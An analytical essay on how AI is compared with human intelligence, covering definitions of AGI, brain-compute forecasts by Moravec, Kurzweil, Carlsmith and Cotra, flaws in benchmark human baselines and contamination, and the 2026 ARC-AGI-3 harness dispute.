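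Chen and his co-authors argue that general intelligence requires both breadth and depth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They think people wrongly add other conditions. As Johnson describes in an article for the University of California, a system doesn't have to be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or exceed human ability. No individual person is perfect or has mastered every field, and exceeding human ability is a матter of superintelligence, which they treat separately. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they rely instead on clear cases: people have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it despite superhuman arithmetic.

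They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. They conclude that the best language models have reached the first two levels. In a test that other researchers at the same university ran in 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they correctly identified the actual humans.

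Many of their replies to objections compare models with people. To the objection that models state falsehoods with confidence, they reply that humans have false memories too. To the objection that models have no body, they reply that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They also argue that a model can be intelligent even if it acts only when a user asks it to, because an oracle that always answered correctly would still be intelligent.

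Some critics think the meaning of the terms shifts during the argument. In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story observes that the piece starts from a definition based on the cognitive tasks humans can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as bias towards humans. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, the piece has excluded a domain in which current models do badly. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises a similar slide from general intelligence to AGI, but objects more to the question itself than to the answer.

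Nature later published a short reply from three researchers, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and his co-authors of confusing success on benchmarks with intelligence. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and developers can train models on questions much like those in the test. Similarly, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed the Turing test by exploiting superficial conversational cues and gullible judges. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) also concludes that rising scores are no evidence that a system meets all the requirements of general intelligence when the available benchmarks don't test for them all.

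The three critics also describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but by different criteria. When evidence was thin or contradictory, people often withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. This is better evidence than the Goostman case because it concerns current technology and shows a specific weakness that matching verdicts can hide.

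Quattrociocchi and colleagues' appeal to the history of the term is less convincing. They name Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the original, demanding standard, but they also object to judging intelligence by behaviour alone, which is exactly what Legg and Hutter's measure does. *Universal Intelligence* treats intelligence as the effect of an agent's capacities and leaves open how the agent works. Its weighted sum also sets no minimum level of reliability, so a system could be erratic in many environments and still score well.

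Other critics argue that no amount of good performance would be enough. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing on Daily Nous, imagines a vast look-up table with a suitable reply to anything a person could type. It would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He infers that how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence, and that it isn't biased to treat a person and a computer differently. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the Nature argument to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of.

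*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a second reply in Nature, makes the point about mechanism differently. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, but engineers know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci holds that this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without appealing to intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its cognitive behaviour. Everything a computer program does follows from its mechanism, so it is hard to see how any program could pass this test. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but his test seems to rule it out for any machine that its builders understand.

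An AI system that does chemistry better than every chemist has outperformed them, even if it needs a power station to run. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* argues that a person with an AI system's memory, data and computing power would do at least as well, and proposes comparing a machine with a human who needs the same energy and space. That would be a reasonable measure of efficiency, but it wouldn't help anyone who wants to know whether AI will outperform people.

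### Whether human intelligence is general

Chen and his co-authors assume that people have general intelligence, and explicitly set aside the view that nobody does. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who was then leaving Meta, defended that view on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he called human generality an illusion, arguing that evolution fitted people to a particular range of tasks and that they don't notice the others. He gave the example of chess, which he thinks all humans play badly because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

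Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that human brains and AI foundation models both approximate such a system. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

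LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even if a brain could learn anything in unlimited time, a real one has finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is a good answer for interpreting graphs, because Hassabis attributes the same theoretical generality to brains and to current AI models, so a graph can't show one ahead of the other on that basis. But he doesn't think the two are equal in practice. At Davos a month later, he said that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, Fortune (2026) reports.

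The four co-authors want to judge AI by how quickly it learns new tasks and how many it can learn. Their goal, which they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. Judging AI this way would avoid a problem that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* attributes to the AI researcher François Chollet, who complained that developers can make a system skilled at a benchmark by using enough training data. The proposal leaves open who decides which tasks are important.

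LeCun would drop the word "general" for both people and AI, but his description of people can also lead to a more generous view of AI. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that if human intelligence is mostly brittle expertise in particular domains, then a system of millions of specialised modules should count as generally intelligent too.

### What each position would accept as surpassing

None of these writers uses the four criteria by name, but each position fits some of them better than others.

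| Position | Criterion it needs | What would count as surpassing people |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Weighted average over all computable environments | A higher total, however uneven |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | None that gives one overall score | Being better at stated tasks in stated environments |
| Schneider | Capability floor, for superintelligence | Superhuman ability with no significant deficits |
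| Chen and colleagues | Strength in many domains, with some gaps allowed | Revolutionary discoveries, their superhuman tier |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Capability floor that includes reliability in new situations | Being more dependable than people on unfamiliar problems |
| Maudlin and Vannacci | No measure of performance is enough | Better performance, plus the right kind of evidence about how the system produces it |
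| Hassabis | Capability floor at human level, with few exceptions | More than matching people at "pretty much any cognitive task" |
| LeCun and co-authors | Dominance in what a system can learn | Learning to beat people at every important human task |

LeCun's criterion is the most demanding of those based on performance, because it requires a system to be able to learn to do every important task better than people. The uneven system with the poor planning score would pass on Legg and Hutter's approach if only the five domains counted, and Chen and his co-authors could call it generally intelligent, since many people are just as weak at something. To meet LeCun's criterion, it would have to learn to plan better than people do, however high its mathematics score.

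## Charts that compare computing power with the human brain

Unlike the drawings of mice and geniuses, which had no unit on the intelligence axis, charts of computing power use operations per second. Their makers count how many a computer can perform, estimate the same number for a brain, and find the year in which the two are equal.

### Two estimates of the brain

Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) estimates the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec, a roboticist, chose the retina because robot-vision programs do similar work. It sends the brain about a million signals, each indicating an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and updates them about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions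 a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. Dividing this among 100 billion neurons gives 1,000 instructions a second for each, so a housefly's 100,000 neurons would be equivalent to 100 MIPS.

Moravec uses chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined positions at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thinks it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

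He then plotted how many MIPS $1,000 could buy, using 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. The points curve upwards on a logarithmic axis, where steady exponential growth would make a straight line. Computing power doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. He expected home computers to match the brain before 2030. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) puts a personal computer of 1997 at just over 100 MIPS, about a millionth of his figure for the brain. Closing that gap takes twenty doublings, which would end in 2017 at one a year, in 2027 at one every 18 months and in 2037 at one every two years.

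In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil instead based his estimate on the connections between neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. His well-known chart marks the computing power of an insect, a mouse, one human brain and all human brains. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain by about 2020 or 2023 (the essay gives both dates), and of all human brains by about 2050.

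Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's. At one doubling a year, computers should take nearly eight years longer to reach it. Kurzweil's predicted date is still no later than Moravec's, because he assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking and that machines built for brain-like calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper to run than ordinary ones.

### What an error in the estimate does to the date

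Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), which he wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report measures computing power in floating point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The method Carlsmith trusts most counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, and he thinks a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. This gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. He allows up to 100 FLOP for each signal, so the full range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second.

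He also reworked Moravec's method. The retina does much more than detect edges and movement. For example, it can anticipate motion and adapt to changes in light. Neural networks that give a fuller prediction of its output use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP a second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The brain might also be a thousand to a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether size is measured by volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying by these factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP a second for the whole brain using Moravec's retina figure, and 10^16 to 10^20 using the neural networks.

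A third method uses the physical limits on a computer that runs on the brain's 20 watts to estimate a rough ceiling of 7 × 10^21. A fourth, which Carlsmith treats only briefly, compares how fast brains and computers move information. He concludes that it is more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, given the right software, and sees a less than 10 percent chance that the task needs more than 10^21.

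The range is this wide because neuroscientists don't know which biological details a model can leave out. They can't reliably measure how a neuron in a living, active brain turns its inputs into outputs. Researchers have had a map of the 302 neurons of a small worm since 1986, but according to Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), they still had no simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions.

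Whether this uncertainty makes the forecast useless depends on how fast computing power grows. A tenfold error in the brain estimate equals 3.3 doublings of computing power, and a hundredfold error equals 6.6. The last row of the table covers the range from 10^13 to 10^17.

| Error in the brain estimate | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 5 years | 6.6 years |
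| 100 times | 6.6 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 10,000 times | 13 years | 20 years | 27 years |

Kurzweil argues that even errors of several factors of ten move the date by relatively few years. That is reasonable if one expects annual doubling, but with slower growth the same errors can move the date by a generation.

Moravec's own dates moved mainly because he began forecasting a much cheaper machine. His *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) recounts that in 1974 he put the brain at 10^12 operations a second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years. By the late 1990s his estimate was 10^14, and his date was about 2030 for a machine costing $1,000 rather than billions of dollars. The hundredfold increase in his estimate explains 7 to 13 years of the delay, and the lower price explains most of the rest.

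### After the crossing

Large computers had passed these estimates by 2020. By Carlsmith's figures, the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10^17 FLOP a second that year. If an instruction, a calculation and a FLOP count as equal, that is 4,000 times Moravec's figure for the brain and 20 times Kurzweil's. A V100, a chip widely used for AI, cost about $10,000 and performed 10^14 FLOP a second. At that price, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP a second, a tenth of what Moravec expected it to buy by 2030 and 1/2,000 of what Kurzweil expected it to buy in 2020 or soon after.

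No AI system in 2020 came close to matching people across domains. Neither forecaster had claimed that hardware alone would be enough, and Kurzweil calls computing power "necessary but not sufficient". Moravec didn't expect anyone to use the largest computers to imitate one person, because he thought they were worth more for simulating physics. He was wrong about that, since AI companies now buy far more expensive machines for AI alone.

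But Moravec was right on the more important point that inadequate hardware was holding AI back. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked ideas. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers had less and less to spend on each machine, and the computing power available to their programs stayed at around 1 MIPS. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, notes that many successful neural-network methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computing power.

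The point at which computer hardware would match the brain's computing power was therefore a fair guide to the decades in which AI would become powerful, but it could not show which skills AI would gain first. Moravec illustrated that order with a landscape in which rising water, representing the growing abilities of computers, covers some skills decades before others. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks.

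### From running an AI to training one

A computer that could run a human-level AI might be far too weak to train one. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) therefore puts training on the axis. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. That is a claim about impact, so even a correct date from her model would not be the date when AI surpasses people at everything. For the anchors to which she gives most weight, she calculates:

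Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs while taking in as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra sets it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the values a model learns, which she expects to be about 3 × 10^14. K and α describe how training data grows with P. H is the time needed to find out whether a change has made the model better or worse. It might be one second for predicting a word and years for running a company, and Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty.

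She also considered three other ways of reading the brain as evidence. Epoch AI summarises the medians and the weight she gave each anchor:

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short H | 10^32 | 15% |
| As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium H | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
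| Neural network, long H | 10^37 | 20% |
| All evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent is the probability that every anchor is too low. Cotra combined these probabilities with forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress, and estimated an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 47 percent chance before 2050.

By 2026, Cotra's median date seemed too late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Effective compute is the amount of computation developers use multiplied by the gain from using it more efficiently. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, based mainly on one study of image classification, and said she had spent less time on this part than on the others. Later data suggested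 the figure was about 3. As a result, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, not the 3.6 she had forecast.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the gap was about twelve factors of ten. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close it in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year in about 12, so the faster rate moves a forecast that starts in 2020 from 2042 to 2032. When John Crox applied the full correction to Tom Davidson's updated version of Cotra's model, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

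### School ages on the axis

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the best-known chart of effective compute in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The curve rises from GPT-2 (2019), which he labelled a preschooler, through GPT-3 (2020), an elementary schooler, to GPT-4 (2023), a smart high-schooler. He expected effective compute to keep growing about tenfold a year, with more computation and better algorithms each contributing half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. He argued that this would bring another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-schooler by 2027, and could produce a system able to do the work of an AI researcher.

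The growth rate has held up well and is close to the 10.7 in Crox's correction. The school labels have a much weaker basis. Aschenbrenner chose them by asking what had impressed people about each model and at what age a child would seem impressive for doing the same. GPT-2 could sometimes write a few connected sentences, while GPT-4 did well on school exams. He acknowledged that the comparison was highly imperfect. Nobody tested children alongside the models, and a preschooler can do many things that GPT-2 couldn't, such as remembering yesterday or finding a lost shoe.

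The labels also don't provide a unit for extending the line. Children gain different abilities at different ages, and nothing establishes that multiplying computation by a given amount adds the same number of school years at every point. The top label, "AI researcher", is a job, not an age. Someone could accept all of the chart's computation figures and still match GPT-4 to a different age.

### How much computation recent models took

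The computation figures are partly guesses. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training computation when it released the model, and outsiders often have to infer the figure for a model from which chips the company used and for how long. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, and training Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 in 2022. Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

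If algorithms became three times as efficient in each of the five years after Cotra's report, training Grok 4 with 2020 methods would have taken about 10^29 FLOP. That is roughly ten times her lifetime anchor and a thousandth of her short-horizon anchor. By this rough calculation, AI has already passed the lifetime anchor, her lowest, without yet having an effect like that of the Industrial Revolution. This is consistent with the low weight she gave that anchor.

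The multiplier of three is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten reports that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. A model's effective compute therefore depends on the task used to measure that progress.

### Predicting progress from an input

Astral Codex Ten defends the use of computing power as a predictor by pointing to its record, which few other quantities from 2020 would have matched. Cotra expected AI to improve smoothly as effective compute grew. Yudkowsky distrusted her anchors and thought a new method might make the calculation irrelevant. By early 2026 no such method had appeared, and correcting two of Cotra's growth figures was enough to bring her forecast in line with current opinion.

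The charts show how much computing power developers put into AI but don't measure what the AI can do, so they can miss real changes in capability. Around 2024, when developers let models use more computation while answering, the length of the tasks that AI could complete began to grow faster. Cotra's axis doesn't record that kind of computation.

The position of the human line is a bigger problem than the slope of the AI line. Astral Codex Ten supports Cotra's anchors by saying they fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it "subjectively feels" like AI still has to go. That is an impression of what AI can do, and checking it would require people and AI systems to attempt the same tasks.

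## Charts of test scores against a human baseline

Charts of test scores, unlike charts of computing power, compare people and AI systems on the same questions. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known one. Each line shows AI scores on one popular benchmark over time, with human performance set at zero. AI took decades to reach human performance on the older benchmarks but only a few years on the newer ones.

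Kiela and colleagues drew the chart to criticize the tests. They wrote that models with super-human scores still "fail on simple challenge examples and falter in real-world scenarios". Their remedy was Dynabench, a website where people write questions to fool a current model. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, models that could score more than 90 percent on older questions scored no more than 50 percent on questions people had written to fool such models.

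### Putting different tests on one scale

Benchmarks differ in their units and in how well AI did at the start, so the chart rescales every score:

Position = 100 × (score - human score) / (human score - first AI score)

The first AI system's score becomes -100 and the human score becomes 0. (Kiela and colleagues used -1 instead of -100.) Kiela and three co-authors updated the chart in 2023 on the blog of the company Contextual AI, explaining that the first score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark, so it depends on which systems the benchmark's creators happened to try.

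Suppose people score 90 on two tests, and AI starts at 20 on the first and 88 on the second. The gap is 70 points on the first test and 2 on the second, so each point AI gains moves its line by about 1.4 on the first and 50 on the second. A two-point gain on the second test then looks as large as a 70-point gain on the first. The same exaggeration applies above zero, where AI outscores people. A perfect score of 100 would appear at +14 on the first test and +500 on the second, although AI would lead people by ten points on both.

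Rescaling doesn't move the crossover point, because the line reaches zero exactly when the AI score equals the human score. But it makes comparisons between tests unreliable. Unless AI started equally far behind humans on both tests, a steeper line doesn't mean that AI learned a skill faster, and a line that reaches zero in less time on a newer test doesn't mean that progress has sped up.

SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, is a real example. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reports that early systems trailed people by nearly 20 points, so each point on the test moves the line on the chart by about 5. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives a score of 90.3 for Microsoft's DeBERTa and 89.8 for people. That half-point lead would put DeBERTa about 2.5 above zero on the chart. The lead was in the average score, and AI still trailed people on some of the tasks.

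Many readers know the chart from Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, which replaces the names of 12 benchmarks with the names of abilities. MNIST, in which a program identifies handwritten digits, becomes "handwriting recognition", and HellaSwag, in which it picks the likeliest continuation of a scene, becomes "predictive reasoning". The new labels are easier to understand, but they turn a result on one test into a claim about a whole ability. The data also end in 2023, so by late 2026 the chart was missing three years of progress.

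A newer chart, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, runs to 2025. For each of 11 benchmarks, it divides the year's best AI score by the human score, so 105 percent means that AI scored 5 percent higher than people. The first AI score no longer affects the slope, which removes the older chart's worst distortion.

The new scale also has weaknesses. If people score 90 percent on a test and AI scores 95, AI appears at about 106 percent of the human level, which looks like a slim lead even though it makes half as many mistakes. If that test has four options per question, random guessing earns 25 percent, which would appear as 28 percent of the human level. The percentages are also easy to misread. Stanford HAI describes performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, as "close to 100%" in 2025, while the same chapter lists raw scores of about 76 to 77 percent for two models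 from that autumn. These figures are consistent if the first is a share of the human score.

### The people behind the human line

Some well-known human baselines come from very few people. The one for ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, came largely from one annotator. If that person had made more mistakes, the same programs would have passed the human baseline sooner.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines the human scores on tests of language understanding, focusing on SuperGLUE and on SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia articles. The best systems beat the human score on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, but the human scores came from very different procedures.

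| SuperGLUE task | Who set the human score | Human score | Best AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a word mean the same in two sentences? | Four annotators without dictionary senses, 300 questions in all, average score | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| Questions about a paragraph | Four native speakers, majority vote, pay unknown | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Five workers per question, 500 questions, majority vote, $17 an hour | 93.6 | 96.0 |
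| Reading with common-sense knowledge | 2,257 online workers, about $3.60 an hour | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| Six other tasks | Five workers per question, 100 questions per task, majority vote, $23.75 an hour | 76.6 to 100 | 72.9 to 100 |

AI systems answered every question in a test, while people usually answered only a sample. On one of the six other tasks, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 questions, or 3 percent of the full set. They got 89 percent right, and the best of the leading systems got 92.4 percent. With a sample that small, chance can easily move a score of 89 by six points in either direction, so the system's lead may not be real.

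A human baseline based on majority vote is higher than one based on the average score. If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94 percent of the time. An AI system that scores 90 percent would score higher than each of the five people but lower than their majority vote.

Low pay and haste lower the human baseline. Declerck and colleagues suspect that pay of $3.60 an hour partly explains why people did so much worse than AI at reading that requires common-sense knowledge. For the first version of SQuAD, researchers advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes. They then scored one worker's answers against the other workers' answers, which probably underestimates human ability because two good readers can choose different words from the text.

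Declerck and colleagues conclude that these scores are no real evidence of superhuman performance, but that the evidence doesn't show people are still better either. Faults in the human baselines make it less certain when AI crossed them, and without a better test nobody can say whether the true date was earlier or later.

Even with a careful study, whoever draws the chart must choose which people the human line represents. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, has two defensible human levels. A forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, reports that typical people average 60 percent but that each puzzle was solved by at least two people. An AI system that scored 80 percent would be well above the average person but below the 100 percent that people have reached collectively.

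Human baselines also differ between other recent benchmarks. *VISTA* (2026) uses the median score of all 106 people who tried each game as the baseline for AI GameStore. For BabyVision, it uses the accuracy of 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree, who each answered all 388 questions. That group is small and unusually educated, but it took the same test as the AI.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, would expose most of these differences. It asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers must also justify comparing AI with anything other than the human average, unless they use the same statistic for AI and humans.

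The AI line hides a similar choice, because it usually follows the best system on each test. In early 2023, the systems that beat people on SuperGLUE had been trained specifically for its tasks. On the task of choosing the more plausible of two alternatives, ChatGPT, a general system, scored 58. Guessing earns 50, the specialized systems scored up to 99.4, and people scored 100. A chart on which AI passes people on ten tests may therefore show ten different systems, none of which passes people on all ten.

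### Which tests reach the chart

Researchers need tests they can score cheaply and consistently, so the charts cover many questions with definite answers and few open-ended tasks. This tends to make AI look closer to surpassing humans in general than it is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, argues that current models can automate a domain when they know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Tasks with definite answers are therefore easy to train on as well as easy to score. Some researchers build tests from professional work to try to cover more of what people do.

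A second bias arises when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. By early 2026, the 15 leading models on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, were within about four points of each other. Readers can't tell from a flat line at the top of such a test's chart whether AI is still improving.

Researchers then replace the saturated test with a harder one. AI saturated GLUE within a year of its release. For its successor, SuperGLUE, researchers looked for tasks on which people were still far ahead, and AI passed the human score on that test even faster, according to Contextual AI. A chart of only the tests in current use makes AI look further behind than it is, because it omits the tests AI has mastered. If the old tests are included, the chart shows one steep climb after another, partly because researchers keep choosing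 tasks that AI is bad at.

Some benchmarks include only questions that AI got wrong. For Humanity's Last Exam, nearly 1,000 experts wrote difficult academic questions, and the organisers rejected any that a leading model answered correctly. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) points out that this filtering explains the very low first scores. In early 2025, GPT-4o got 2.7 percent and o1 got 8 percent. By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3 percent.

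Selecting questions that a current model fails can produce such a rise even without any progress. In a hypothetical case, two equally good models each answer half of 1,000 questions correctly, with no correlation between which questions they get right. If researchers keep only the 500 questions that the first model fails, the first model scores 0 percent on the finished test and the second scores about 50 percent. If the second model comes out a year later, the chart shows a gain of about 50 points, even though neither model is better. Real models get many of the same questions right, so the effect is smaller in practice, but selection still makes AI look too weak at first and its later progress look too fast.

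Riemer and Peter attribute the later rise in scores to developers training models for the exam. The scores alone aren't enough to establish this, because a model that had learned more science would also score higher.

### Leaked and faulty questions

Contamination happens when a model's training data includes test questions or their answers. It makes AI look better than it is, sometimes much better. Declerck and colleagues describe a language model that scored 76 percent on a set of factual questions, but less than 2 percent on those where its training data contained neither the question nor the answer. Stanford HAI recounts accusations in 2025, which Meta disputed, that the company may have trained its Llama 4 model on test data.

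Keeping the questions secret doesn't fully solve the problem. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how Google's Gemini 3 worked on a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, in which numbers stand for colours. The model's output identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the code those puzzles use, although the prompt included neither the code nor the test's name. ARC Prize concludes that puzzles of this type were well represented in its training data. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions. The model then scores well on secret puzzles it has never seen, with much less need to work out anything new.

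Faulty questions can bias a comparison in AI's favour too. In one SuperGLUE task, the official answers accept "mass of the object" as a cause of changes in motion but reject "the object's mass". A sensible person will treat the two phrases the same and lose a point on one of them. A model trained on similar material may learn the answer writers' habits and get credit for both. If 10 of 100 official answers are wrong, a person who answers every question correctly will score 90, while a model that has learned some of the errors could score 93 and appear superhuman.

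It is uncertain how common such faults are. Stanford HAI reports invalid-question rates from 2 percent on a mathematics test to 42 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. But the axis of its chart is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If it means that here, the 42 percent applies only to those 50 questions, and the rate across all of GSM8K could be far lower.

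### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of what it means for AI scores to cross a human baseline, because ARC Prize designed it around a human comparison and AI scores rose from near zero to the top of the scale in six months. It has 135 small games played on a grid of coloured squares. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to discover them by acting. The score depends on how few actions they take to complete each level.

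ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each candidate game at a test centre in San Francisco. Its paper reports 486 participants, while its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. Participants were paid $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, and could spend up to 30 minutes on each game. A game entered the benchmark only if at least two of the ten finished every level.

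For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If four or five people did, it is the third-best result. An AI system's score on the level is:

Level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A system that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25 percent, and one that needs 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the first counts for one-fifteenth of the score and the last for one-third. The Decoder reported that when the test came out, a system gained nothing by using fewer actions than the human baseline. In the April version of the paper, a fast level could slightly offset a slow one, but the total for a game still couldn't exceed 100 percent.

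Forum user momom2 accuses ARC Prize of arranging the measure to guarantee a high human score. The criticism is fair for the 100 percent line. "Humans can solve 100%" means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person did. If two out of ten people finish a game, the baseline for its last level comes only from those two. A person who finishes every game using twice the baseline number of actions would score only 25 percent.

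But in March 2026 it hardly mattered where the human baseline was set. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent, about what a system would get by finishing only the first level of 4 of the 55 games at the human pace. Any reasonable human baseline would have been far higher, since in many of the games six or more people had solved every level.

By September, the main dispute was over the test conditions. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which gives it tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize had at first refused to use special harnesses for its official scores because they could contain human solutions to particular games. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that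 the official setup had held back the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI's alternative let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories, neither of which is specific to any game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both approaches on the same day in September. With the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent. With the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations, it scored 99.9 percent. It still scored 96.7 percent with the adapter when set to no extra reasoning effort.

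The 62.7 percent score is better for measuring progress because the Standard harness is the same for every company and resembles the setup used in March. The widely quoted jump from Sol's 7.8 percent to Astra's 99.9 percent compares a Standard result with a Provider Adapter result. TNW acknowledged making this mistake in its own coverage in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, the jump was from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still very large.

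The run with the adapter is better evidence that AI has passed the human baseline. The model keeps its earlier reasoning, so its conditions are closer to those of people, who remember what they thought a minute ago without deciding what to write down. With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. These action counts are stronger evidence than the 99.9 percent score, which is capped and so can't show how far ahead AI is. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of actions, but it accepts that Astra surpassed human parity on this measure.

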